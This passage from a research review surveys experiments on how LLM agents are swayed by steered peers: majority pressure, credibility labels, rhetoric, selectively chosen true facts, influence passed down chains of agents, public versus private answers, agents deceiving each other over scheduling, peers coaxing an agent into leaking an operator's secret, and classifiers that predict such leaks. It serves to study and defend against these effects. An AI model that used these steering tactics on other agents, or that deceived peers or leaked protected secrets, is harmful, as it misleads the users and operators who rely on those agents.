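| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% (no significant change) |
| Same model family | 16.4% (no significant change) |
| Rival model family | 6.9% |
| Own colour group | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |
| Safety-aligned | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

Labelling peers as members of a different colour group reduced yielding more than any other label, even though the groups were arbitrary. Because these peers were always wrong, a model that ignored everyone in the other group would have appeared vigilant, but it would have ignored them just as firmly if they had been right. Models facing a wrong majority from their own group even yielded more often when one peer from another group gave the correct answer (21.4% of the time) than when nobody dissented (16.7%).

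Reasoning step by step removed most of this effect. It halved the rate of yielding to unlabelled peers to 6.7% and left only small differences between the colour groups, so agents that reason before they act may be less open to this kind of influence than the table suggests.

Two studies come closer to measuring noticing. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. They presented the same comments as the work of a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or gave no source. Humans had written all the comments with AI help, so most of the labels were false. The models rated the fallacious comments lower by about the same amount under every label. The labels swayed the 505 human participants more. On a five-point scale, they rated the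 logic of fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the label named a human, but 2.53 when it named an AI. However, the models were asked to judge the logic, which an agent listening to a peer during another task usually isn't asked to do.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. It showed models the same proposed answer and attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, 40 model versions rated the answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on average when it was labelled their own than when it was labelled another assistant's. This small preference didn't affect their actions in a matched test, where 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because they made no mistakes, harder questions might still reveal a difference.

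The table compares the effects of each label on noticing and on yielding.

| Label | Effect on noticing | Effect on yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | No clear effect on spotting fallacies (Nahar and colleagues) | AI peers gained influence over models told that they were AI too (Soffer and colleagues) |
| The model's own work or another's | Slightly kinder ratings for its own (Satla and Nagaraj) | None found |
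| Expert | Not tested | Large increase (Bajaj and Tiganj) |
| Senior rank | Not tested | Small increase (Vijjini and colleagues) |
| Same or rival model family | Not tested | Decrease for rivals (Soffer and colleagues) |
| Arbitrary group | Not tested | Small increase for the model's own group, large decrease for the other |
| Safety credential | Not tested | Increase with the credential, decrease without it |

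Nobody has tested whether the labels with the largest effects on yielding also affect whether an agent notices that a peer is being steered. Bajaj and Tiganj, for example, allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer, so a model could not express doubt. In the supplier scene, calling the peer a purchasing expert would probably make the listening agent more likely to sign with the expensive firm, but it is unclear whether the label would also make the agent less suspicious.

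## How wording, tone and length affect susceptibility

Agents respond to how a peer presents its advice as well as to the evidence it gives, though presentation usually affects them less than the number of peers who agree. A peer can sound like an expert without having the title. In the supplier scene, for example, it could recommend the more expensive firm in three confident paragraphs instead of one hesitant line. An ideal listener would respond only to the evidence that the longer version adds.

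### One agent, five peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested an agent that reads the answers and reasoning of five peers before making a final choice for its user. They instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, inventing support if necessary. These peers wrote their own arguments, and the listening agent didn't know about the instructions or which answer they favoured.

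The researchers first varied the number of steered peers, using the same model for all six agents. The table shows the listening agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. The figures are averages over 1,400 questions, calculated from the results for each subject.

| Model | No steered peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 25.2% |
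| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.9% | 57.1% | 53.9% | 39.4% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.6% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 28.8% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.6% | 41.5% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 22.1% |

Two steered peers lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a third, which gave them a majority, lowered it by another 6 to 15 points. With five steered peers, Gemma scored far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it was almost certainly following the group. A reasoning model, o4-mini, did little better. On one set of questions about social bias, its accuracy fell from 98.6% with two steered peers to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

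Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose each peer independently gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, so it picks any given wrong one about 4.4% of the time. If three peers choose A and two choose B, A is 0.60/0.044, or about 13.5, times as likely as B to be right. This reasoning fails when one hidden source directs all three peers who chose A, because their agreement then adds no evidence. The listening agent was also instructed to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", which encouraged it to follow the group.

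Ko and colleagues varied the steered peers' relative ability by changing the model behind them. They call this "perceived expertise" because the agent saw no titles or model names and could judge expertise only from the arguments. When a Qwen2.5 7B agent faced three steered peers, upgrading the peers from the 7B model to the 14B model lowered the agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 29.9% to 22.6%. On a test of recognizing whether a request needs an outside tool, its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 28.0%.

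The most capable model wasn't always the most persuasive. With GPT-4o behind the steered peers, the same agent scored 25.2% and 32.8% on the two tests. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more convincing. GPT-4o may also have produced weaker arguments for answers it could recognize as wrong, but the study didn't test this. The researchers didn't ask the listening agent how expert its peers seemed. In one published example, a 7B agent sided with a single 14B peer against four honest ones, but its explanation discussed only the question without mentioning any peer.

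Expanding one steered peer's argument from a sentence to three paragraphs had its largest effect on Qwen2.5 14B in BBQ, a test of social bias built from short stories. Some of the stories contain the answer, and for the others the right answer is "unknown". When the story contained the answer, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions about race. When it didn't, length made almost no difference. The longer arguments had about 250 words instead of 55 and may also have made more points, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of added content.

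Finally, three steered peers stressed their credibility, their logic or the emotional side of the question. The table compares all four factors for Qwen2.5 14B as the listening agent, with changes in percentage points.

| What changed | BBQ | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three steered peers instead of none | −24.2 | −15.3 |
| Three steered peers use the 14B model instead of the 7B | −9.5 | −6.1 |
| One steered peer writes three paragraphs instead of a sentence | −5.0 | −0.7 |
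| Three steered peers adopt a rhetorical style | Up to −7 when the answer is "unknown", no effect otherwise | Lower with appeals to credibility and logic |

The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead with rhetoric, and sometimes did slightly better. But the comparison probably understates the effect of style, because the steered peers in the supposedly neutral condition already had instructions to sound persuasive, and some to sound authoritative.

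The listening agents could reply only with an answer, so these results measure whether they resisted influence, not whether they noticed it. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked for explanations and published four. One agent cited "the majority of the responses", and another found the emotional arguments "more nuanced". No agent questioned a peer's honesty in these explanations, but four selected examples are weak evidence.

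### Confidence in debate

In a debate, agents exchange arguments over several rounds, so honest peers have a chance to answer a misleading one. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, tested whether this helps when one participant argues confidently for wrong answers. That agent's aim was hidden, but it came up with its own arguments. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt.

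Accuracy and agreement with the adversary are more informative together. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) explains that a successful adversary should lower accuracy and win more agreement with its own answer. If accuracy fell without that agreement, the debate might only have confused the other agents.

Kraidia and colleagues also found that letting agents look up documents, even poor ones, could strengthen the adversary because the added material made its flawed arguments seem more credible. A listening agent that treats references as a sign of reliability would therefore be easier to mislead.

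A confident model can mislead its peers even when all of them are honest. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models diagnose plants from photographs and debate their answers. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning as the cause of 324 changes to its own verdict. No hidden source was involved, so a peer's persistence is poor evidence either that it is right or that someone is steering it.

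In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a judge chose between a factual answer and a forceful defence of a false one, without knowing which was which. The answers ran from 30 to 300 words. The judges were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and they made some of their errors with high confidence.

Reasoning makes an agent somewhat harder to persuade, but also makes it more persuasive to others. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models held their initial beliefs more firmly and persuaded others far more often when they shared their reasoning.

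### Suggestions, facts and instructions

A peer can present the same recommendation as an order, a fact or an option. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this kind of difference using a rule in the agent's own instructions, with no peer or hidden source. Twelve models worked as purchasing assistants and chose among five suppliers. An environmental regulation favoured two certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others.

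When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, the models chose one 98% of the time on average. When they said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, the average fell to 70%. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under both wordings, while GLM 4.7 Flash fell from 83% to 19%. The neutral wording also left out what the regulation required, so missing information rather than the softer tone may explain some of the drop.

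Across all the experiments, the agents mentioned the rule in 96% of the more than 6,000 violations. They had noticed the rule and found a reason to set it aside, much as agents in earlier experiments raised a concern about a payment and then made the payment.

Agents may be swayed less by a peer's orders than by its arguments, because a peer has no authority to give orders. The closest evidence comes from models that return only a choice, a probability or a score. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) found that outside comments adding no facts reversed 34.7% of one such model's correct decisions. In a separate test, they found that explicit instructions moved only 1.8% of its decisions to an attacker's target.

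Smith and colleagues found that influencing agents in workplaces with an overseer appealed to authority in 87% of persuasion transcripts and to scarcity in 11%. They used friendliness or flattery in 4% to 88% of transcripts, depending on the model. These figures don't measure how well each tactic worked.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuasion lasts by checking an agent's stance on a controversial claim again after eight unrelated exchanges. In GPT and Mistral models, endorsements by authorities and appeals to evidence had the most lasting effect, while appeals to logic and urgency had less. In a Llama model, none of these tactics had a more lasting effect than using no tactic at all.

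### The same game in friendlier words

In strategic games, researchers can change the wording while keeping the rewards fixed. The best-known such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Gharagozlou (2026) reanalysed results from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four strategic games. Describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as a business deal raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points.

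*Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested strategic advice that conflicted with the setting. Cooperative advice shifted cooperation by up to 34% in competitive settings, while competitive advice shifted it by at most 2% in cooperative ones. If the models cooperated often in the cooperative settings, they had plenty of room to cooperate less, so a ceiling on the scores wouldn't explain the difference. Training that favours helpful behaviour might explain it, because cooperative advice would then push the models in a direction they already lean.

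These experiments varied the game description and the advice, neither of which came from a hidden source. They suggest that an appeal to cooperate may influence an agent more than an appeal to compete, but the largest shifts may not be typical.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond to changes in wording. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit numerical rewards to realistic dilemmas made several models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, choose the best outcome for everyone 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it more often.

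Changing the story around a task sometimes makes little difference. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) redescribed a game about contributing to a common fund as a community project, and Llama 3.3 70B still contributed about 94% of its tokens. The paper reports no significant change in the main behaviours. However, the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, a drop that is hard to dismiss without more runs.

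### Misleading with true statements

A peer can also mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose it truthfully reports that the more expensive supplier delivered every order on time last month, but leaves out the late deliveries in each of the five months before that. The listening agent could verify the statement and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this on 1,090 rumours from six news events. They selected posts grounded in real reports and arranged them in a simulated social-media feed to suggest a rumour without stating it as fact. An agent first summarised the feed without knowing the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported it. The agent didn't know who had written the posts, that they were coordinated, or what conclusion they were meant to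 support.

The commercial models accepted 74.4% of the rumours on average and the open models 70.3%. The rate exceeded 65% in 12 of the 14 models. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, although neither fact established this. In another case, the agent took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages.

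These rates measure belief without adequate support rather than belief in falsehoods, since a rumour can turn out to be true. Acceptance depended on how the posts were arranged as well as on whether they were true. For one event, the full procedure produced 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt.

Having more agents examine the evidence didn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read both the feed and the five agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five agents were sincere, unlike the steered peers in the experiment by Ko and colleagues, but their judgments weren't independent because they had all read the same selected material.

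No experiment seems to have directly compared lies with one-sided facts. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated company, relatively few of the agents' doubts concerned pretexts or selective accounts, which hints at a difference. To test this, peers could promote the same wrong choice in messages of similar length, some making false claims and others making true but incomplete ones. The listening agent would need documents that could expose both the lies and the omissions. Otherwise, a difference in suspicion might only reflect which kind of message was easier to check.

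### Whether persuasive messages arouse less suspicion

The number of agreeing peers, the quality of their arguments and the selection of facts clearly affect agents' decisions. The effects of length, confidence and rhetorical style depend more on the model and the task. Most of these experiments didn't measure suspicion, so a feature that makes agents yield could leave their suspicion unchanged or raise it.

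Other experiments suggest that plausible reasons probably attract less suspicion than open pressure, but nobody has measured persuasion and suspicion together on the same peer messages. Overseers who rejected a request after a threat usually named the coercion. Jiang and colleagues found that their detectors were much worse at recognising covert commercial advice when it sounded neutral. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, likewise found that rewording could make a deception classifier rate deceptive statements as truthful.

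Honest peers can be persuasive too, so a listening agent can't treat persuasiveness as a warning sign. Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to promote rumours and non-rumour claims. A separate model then scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each feed promoted its claim. The scores averaged 0.90 for rumours and 0.89 for the other claims, and they separated the two groups no better than guessing.

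Checking whether at least one post would have established the claim by itself worked somewhat better. Such a post appeared in 38.8% of the feeds promoting claims that were not rumours, but in only 6.3% of those promoting rumours. But an agent that distrusted every feed without one would have rejected about 61% of the non-rumour feeds.

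## Whether agents yield in public, in private or both

Most experiments on persuasive peers record one output per agent, either its final answer or what it wrote where its peers could read it. Suppose the listening agent in the supplier scene responds to the praise for the more expensive firm with "Good points, let's also look at delivery times." It may be politely avoiding agreement, or it may already have chosen that firm. The transcript can't show which, because agents in a group discussion rarely have to state their answers, and they choose their words for an audience.

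A private probe avoids this problem by asking the agent directly. The software takes everything the agent can currently see, adds a question such as "Which supplier is better?", records the reply and leaves both out of the conversation. This works more cleanly on language models than on people, who remember their answers and may try to stay consistent later. A chat model works only from its fixed weights and the text it receives, so a question and reply left out of the conversation can't affect what it writes there next. Researchers can also return to a saved conversation and ask the agent several differently worded questions at the same point.

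### Holding a false answer without voicing it

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, used private probes to follow group chats between ten agents, all running on the same model. The agents spent 16 rounds discussing one factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. Each agent spoke once per round and could see the previous five rounds. The researchers instructed none, one or three of the agents to argue for a particular false answer, in this case Orchies instead of Amsterdam. These steered peers wrote their own messages and were told to sound confident without inventing sources. The other agents could see which answer the steered peers favoured, but not that anyone had assigned it. Nobody warned them or told them to check facts.

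After every round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent the factual question. When nobody pressed the false answer, 0.6% of these agents held it at the end. One steered peer raised the share to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Across the 18 combinations of six models and three question sets, the share ranged from 19% to 74% with one steered peer and from 27% to 81% with three.

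Ordinary agents yielded much more often in private than in public. With three steered peers, they gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. The table shows what they wrote in the chat, grouped by their private answer.

| In the chat, the agent | Private answer false | Private answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the false answer | 34% | 2% |
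| Did neither | 58% | 36% |
| Rejected the false answer | 7% | 62% |

On these averages, about two in five of the messages that didn't endorse the false answer came from an agent that held it. In one conversation, an agent called Grace had already given the false answer, "Orchies", in private. In the chat, it noted how many of the others had come across Amsterdam and wondered why there was a discrepancy. Grace answered "Orchies" again after the round, even though its message could be read as suspicion.

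An agent would also seem to be hiding its view if a later speaker in the same round changed its mind after it had spoken. This explains little of the gap, since agents already held 87.7% of the false private answers before the round began. Agents with the right answer rejected the false one in the chat most of the time, so agents do not simply avoid stating answers there. The public rate may be somewhat too low, because the language model that labelled the messages could have missed implicit endorsements.

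An agent that knows the right answer can still have good reason to switch if several peers seem to disagree with it independently. Suppose it is 85% sure of Amsterdam and gives Orchies a 1% chance, and that an honest peer names the right town 80% of the time and any particular wrong town 2% of the time. After one peer names Orchies, Amsterdam is still about twice as likely (0.85 × 0.02 against 0.01 × 0.80). After three peers name it independently, Orchies is about 750 times as likely as Amsterdam. The 44.8% figure for a single steered peer is harder to justify, because a peer that repeats itself for 16 rounds adds no new evidence.

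The experiment measures whether agents yield in private, but not whether they notice that a peer is being steered, because the probe asked about the painter, not the peers. It can't measure vigilance either. No honest peer was assigned to press a correct answer on agents that were wrong, so the agents' openness to good corrections is unknown.

### Alone with the steered peer

If agents in a group caught each other's errors, an ordinary agent should be less likely to adopt a steered peer's false answer when honest peers are present than when it is alone with the steered peer. Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing one steered peer with one ordinary agent on a sample of the same questions. The table shows the share of ordinary agents that privately held the false answer at the end.

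| Model | In a group of ten | Alone with the steered peer |
|---|---|---|
| HY3 | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9% | 83.3% |
| Average | 39.3% | 45.6% |

The average difference between pairs and groups was 6.3 points, which isn't statistically significant, even though the steered peer wrote half of the messages in a pair and only a tenth in a group. The average also hides opposite effects, since being in a group helped GPT-OSS-120B and hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The figures for individual models are rough because they come from only ten questions from each set.

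In Ko and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, steering two of five peers lowered a listening agent's accuracy by less than 5 points. Every honest peer in that experiment stated an answer, and the agent chose once. In the group chat, honest agents could leave the false answer unchallenged, and some adopted it and then helped spread it.

Knowing the right answer beforehand didn't reliably stop an agent from adopting a false one. On one question set, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of the questions correctly before any discussion. After facing three steered peers, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

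### Agreeing in public and dissenting off the record

An agent can also do the reverse and agree in public with a view it rejects in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two agents debate for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The agents' roles gave them reasons to disagree. At each turn, an agent made an off-the-record statement and then a public one. The researchers told it that the other agent would never see the off-the-record statement. Both statements had to begin with one of the two possible decisions.

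In some runs, the researchers added a past favour or a future dependence that gave one agent a reason to avoid open disagreement. These runs had no hidden source. The pressured agent knew its partner's role and their relationship, and the partner wrote its own words. Nobody told either agent to agree or to persuade.

The pressured agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8% of turns without the added pressure and in 39.9% with it. When the added facts supported the agent's own position instead, they differed in 0.5% of turns, so extra background alone doesn't cause the difference. The table gives the rates for each model.

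| Model | No added pressure | Past favour | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
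| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Some agents explained why their public and private positions differed. In the promotion debate, one said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". It added that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

A low rate in this table doesn't prove that a model resisted the pressure, because an agent that yields both in public and in private also gives matching answers. GPT-OSS-120B rarely gave different answers in public and in private, yet in the group chats with three steered peers it privately adopted false answers more often than any other model.

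### Why the mismatch runs in opposite directions

Social psychologists distinguish *compliance*, agreeing aloud while privately disagreeing, from *private acceptance*, a real change of mind. People facing a majority mostly comply, whereas a persistent minority tends to change what people think more than what they say. Huang and colleagues point out that three steered peers out of ten are a minority, so their result fits the human pattern. Most earlier studies that compared agents' public and private answers, including *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found compliance.

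Differences in design could also explain the contrast. For debaters in the dual-channel study, disagreeing had negative consequences, and each agent's role gave it its own reasons to hold out. Agents in the group chat could disagree without consequence, and a peer's statement about a painter's birthplace could count as evidence. They could also ignore the claim altogether, whereas the debaters had to state a decision every time and so couldn't adopt a view without revealing it. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time.

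Which mismatch between public and private answers is more dangerous depends on how the group makes decisions. If a committee of agents chooses the supplier by open vote, a hidden source needs only public agreement, and private doubts don't change the result. If the listening agent signs the contract by itself, its private answer matters more. A supervisor who reads only the discussion might then see the agent hedge politely until it signs, and miss that it had been persuaded.

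### Why a private answer may not be the true one

A private answer is still text that a model wrote in response to a prompt. An agent told that a statement is off the record is still writing for an audience, but the audience is now a confidant. If its prompt says it is, for example, a junior colleague who owes someone a favour, it may write the candid aside that such a character would make. The low rate of disagreement between public and private answers without added pressure shows that the promise of confidentiality doesn't cause the split on its own. The promise and the pressure together might still suggest a familiar story for the model to follow. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the off-the-record statement as a second output to compare with the first, and don't claim that it reveals what the model believes.

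In the group chats, Huang and colleagues told agents to answer the probe from their knowledge "and what was discussed", so an agent might merely have summarised the chat. To check this, the researchers returned to saved conversations with three steered peers and asked agents what they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Of the agents that had first given the false answer, 86.4% repeated it and 9.1% returned to the correct one.

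They then hid which earlier messages were the agent's own, in case it was trying to stay consistent with itself, and the share was 53.9%. Finally, they asked what the group had concluded. Some agents named the false answer as the group's but still gave the correct one as their own, so agents can distinguish the two questions. Models differed in how much the wording mattered. Asking for the agent's own view lowered Gemma's rate from 69.8% to 54.8%, but left Mistral's almost unchanged (66.4% and 66.9%).

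If an agent gives the same answer when a question is worded several ways, that answer is good evidence of what the agent will say when asked alone. It is weaker evidence of what the agent will do, since the agents that Robinson and colleagues tested followed malicious advice to choose options they rated poorly when asked separately.

### When a peer changes what an agent does

Smith and colleagues measured agents' actions in the two peer workplaces they built. In the research forum, a peer's concealed aim made the listening agent change direction 21.4 percentage points more often. The peer could influence the agent only through its own forum posts and was told not to invent facts. The model that scored these changes read the agent's working files as well as its posts, so the agent had changed its work and not just what it told its peer.

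In the scheduling workplace, each assistant knew that the other represented a user, but saw only its own user's calendar and didn't know that the other might have permission to lie. The influencing assistant scored 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for another slot that suited its user, and 0 for a slot its user had already booked or for no meeting. Without undue influence, the two nearly always settled on the one slot that suited both, for an average score of 0.51. Deception raised the average by about 0.28.

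This gain hurt the listening agent's own user, who always had another booking in the influencer's preferred slot. The listening agent gave up that slot to a deceptive peer in 53% of runs when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% on Gemma 4 31B and 84% on GPT-5.4 mini. Claude resisted argument almost completely, even though it often acted on false claims about someone's diary. When the peer was told to persuade without inventing anything, Claude gave up the slot in only 1% of runs, compared with 47% for Gemma and 62% for GPT-5.4 mini.

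It is unknown whether these agents suspected anything. The scoring covered the outcome, the quality of the research and the influencer's messages, but not whether the target voiced suspicion, and nobody asked the targets for their views in private. An assistant that gave up its user's slot may have believed the false claim, or may have doubted it but conceded to get the meeting booked. Asking the assistant a private question after each message, such as "Is the other user really unavailable at nine?", would help show which.

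### When an agent gives in

Private adoption can happen fast. In the group chats with three steered peers, five of the six models reached half of their final rate within one round, and about 80% of the eventual adoption had occurred by round four. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest rate after the first round (23%) and the highest at the end (76%), so an agent that holds out early may still give in later.

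Agents that still held the correct answer rarely endorsed the false one in public, but those that did were more likely to adopt it privately. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the correct answer and spoke first in a round, before anyone else could sway them. By the end of the round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false answer in the chat held it privately, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. The endorsement may have helped change the agent's mind, or it may just have been the first sign that the agent was wavering.

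Redirecting a piece of research takes longer. In a pilot by Smith and colleagues with one pair of models, the listening agent changed direction in 20% of runs limited to 8 turns and 64% of runs limited to 16, though only 15 runs had the 8-turn limit.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested whether anyone could predict that an agent would give in. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A peer that needed the secret asked for it over as many as 20 rounds. The agent leaked the secret in 66 of 152 conversations when it ran on Qwen3-32B and in 146 of 238 on gpt-oss-20b. It never leaked the secret when the peer didn't ask. Because the peer asked openly and wrote its own messages, the experiment bears on when an agent yields but not on whether it notices steering.

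Raghav trained a simple classifier on the model's activations from just before each output, much as Ye and colleagues did for role labels. The classifier had to rank outputs from the same scenario and round, so it couldn't succeed only by learning that leaks tend to come early. The table gives its AUROC, where guessing scores 50%.

| What the classifier had to predict | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
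| Whether the agent would ever leak the secret | 53% | 61% |
| Whether it would leak in this round or the next | 67% | 64% |
| Whether the output after this one would leak | 75% | 62% |
| Whether the output it was about to write would leak | 96% | 91% |

The signal was weak early on and strong only at the act. The weak early signal doesn't show that the agent was firm until then, because the outcome also depended on messages the peer had not yet written. Much of the late signal seems to come from the latest message. A classifier that used only the words in the conversation scored 93% and 86% on the final question, close to the scores of the classifier that used activations. The activation classifier also reacted to disclosures that the rules allowed, so it probably detects an upcoming disclosure of a secret more than a decision to break a rule.

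The classifier can warn of a leak in time to stop it, but it raises many false alarms. In new conversations with Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of 38 leaks before the agent wrote them, but only 24% of the outputs it flagged were leaks. The classifier also raised at least one alarm in 59% of the conversations where the agent never gave in.

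## How steering travels through an intermediary

A hidden source can steer a peer without instructing it. In the supplier scene, the outsider could plant glowing reviews of the more expensive firm where the peer will read them. The peer then sincerely recommends that firm to the listening agent, which passes the recommendation to a third agent that signs the contract. Neither the listening agent nor the third agent sees the reviews. How much the outsider influences the final decision depends on what each agent passes on and what else it knows.

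### Down a chain of three agents

Hsu and colleagues built chains that follow this pattern. Only the first agent read the ten comments about recalling a politician, and the second and third were not told that the comments existed. The table shows how far the comments shifted each agent's verdict compared with runs without them, on the scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for).

| Agent | Shift from comments favouring recall | Shift from comments opposing recall |
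|---|---|---|
| First | +0.171 | −0.066 |
| Second | +0.105 | −0.058 |
| Third | +0.078 | −0.047 |

The comments opposing recall had a weaker effect, and the first agent's shift in that direction isn't statistically clear by itself. The two columns don't fairly compare the two directions, because the researchers filtered only the opposing comments for quality.

The size of the effect depended heavily on which model was the first agent. Comments favouring recall moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07. Ten extreme comments moved the first agent by 0.205, about twice as far as ten mild ones (0.104). Adding more comments didn't increase the effect. Fifty had less effect than ten, and a hundred had about the same.

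The second agent kept about 61% of the first agent's shift, and the third kept about 74% of the second's, so more than half of the shift was gone by the third agent. A smaller proportion was lost at the second step than at the first, so a longer chain may not remove the rest. When all three agents could read the comments, the later agents' shift was larger by 0.032, which suggests that keeping suspect material away from later agents helps a little.

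Later agents had evidence besides the verdict passed to them, because every agent received the same background from Wikipedia and the politicians' own Facebook posts. The researchers knew what verdict each model reached from this evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the agent received a verdict that differed from the one it would have reached by itself. It moved away from the received verdict in 42% of these cases, and in 22% it gave exactly the verdict it would have reached by itself. On average, agents closed about a quarter of the gap between the received verdict and their own.

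The setting made it easier for agents to resist the earlier verdict, because the instructions described it as "for reference only" and told the agent to form its own judgement from the evidence. In the supplier scene, a listening agent with no delivery records of its own would have no evidence to check. Agents were also more likely to adopt a verdict unchanged when it came from the same model (76%) than from a different one (53%), although the disagreements were about equally large in both cases. Ko and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they found that agents were easily swayed by arguments from their own model family.

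Most of the influence passed through the agent's reason rather than its verdict and confidence. When an agent passed on its full message, later agents ended up 0.097 away from their own evidence-based verdict. That distance was 0.067 when it passed on only the reason, and 0.021 when it passed on only the verdict and confidence. The reason might have included a conclusion in words, so this doesn't prove that the arguments themselves influenced later agents.

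A listening agent would have had trouble tracing these reasons back to the comments. A separate model compared the first agent's reasons with the comments and found a restated claim in only 4.9% of the reasons. The other 95.1% came from agents whose verdicts had still moved by 0.147 on average. These agents wrote more negatively than without the comments, but negative writing about a politician is weak evidence of a hidden source. Searching a peer's message for suspicious claims would therefore miss most of this steering. The study didn't ask the later agents whether they suspected anything.

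### A model of repeated influence

Each agent in those chains spoke once. In a group conversation, agents hear from each other again and again, and a small pull in each round can add up. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions, captures this in one line:

x(t+1) = SWx(t) + (I − S)x(0)

Here x(t) is the list of all the agents' opinions after round t, and x(0) is the list of opinions they started with. W is a table of weights. Its entry w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's current opinion, including its own when i = j, and each row adds up to 1. S is a table with the agents' susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A susceptibility of 0 means that an agent never moves from its starting opinion, and 1 means that it has no attachment to that opinion at all. I is the identity matrix, with ones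 on the diagonal, so I − S holds each agent's attachment to where it started. For a single agent with susceptibility s_i, the equation becomes

x_i(t+1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i)x_i(0)

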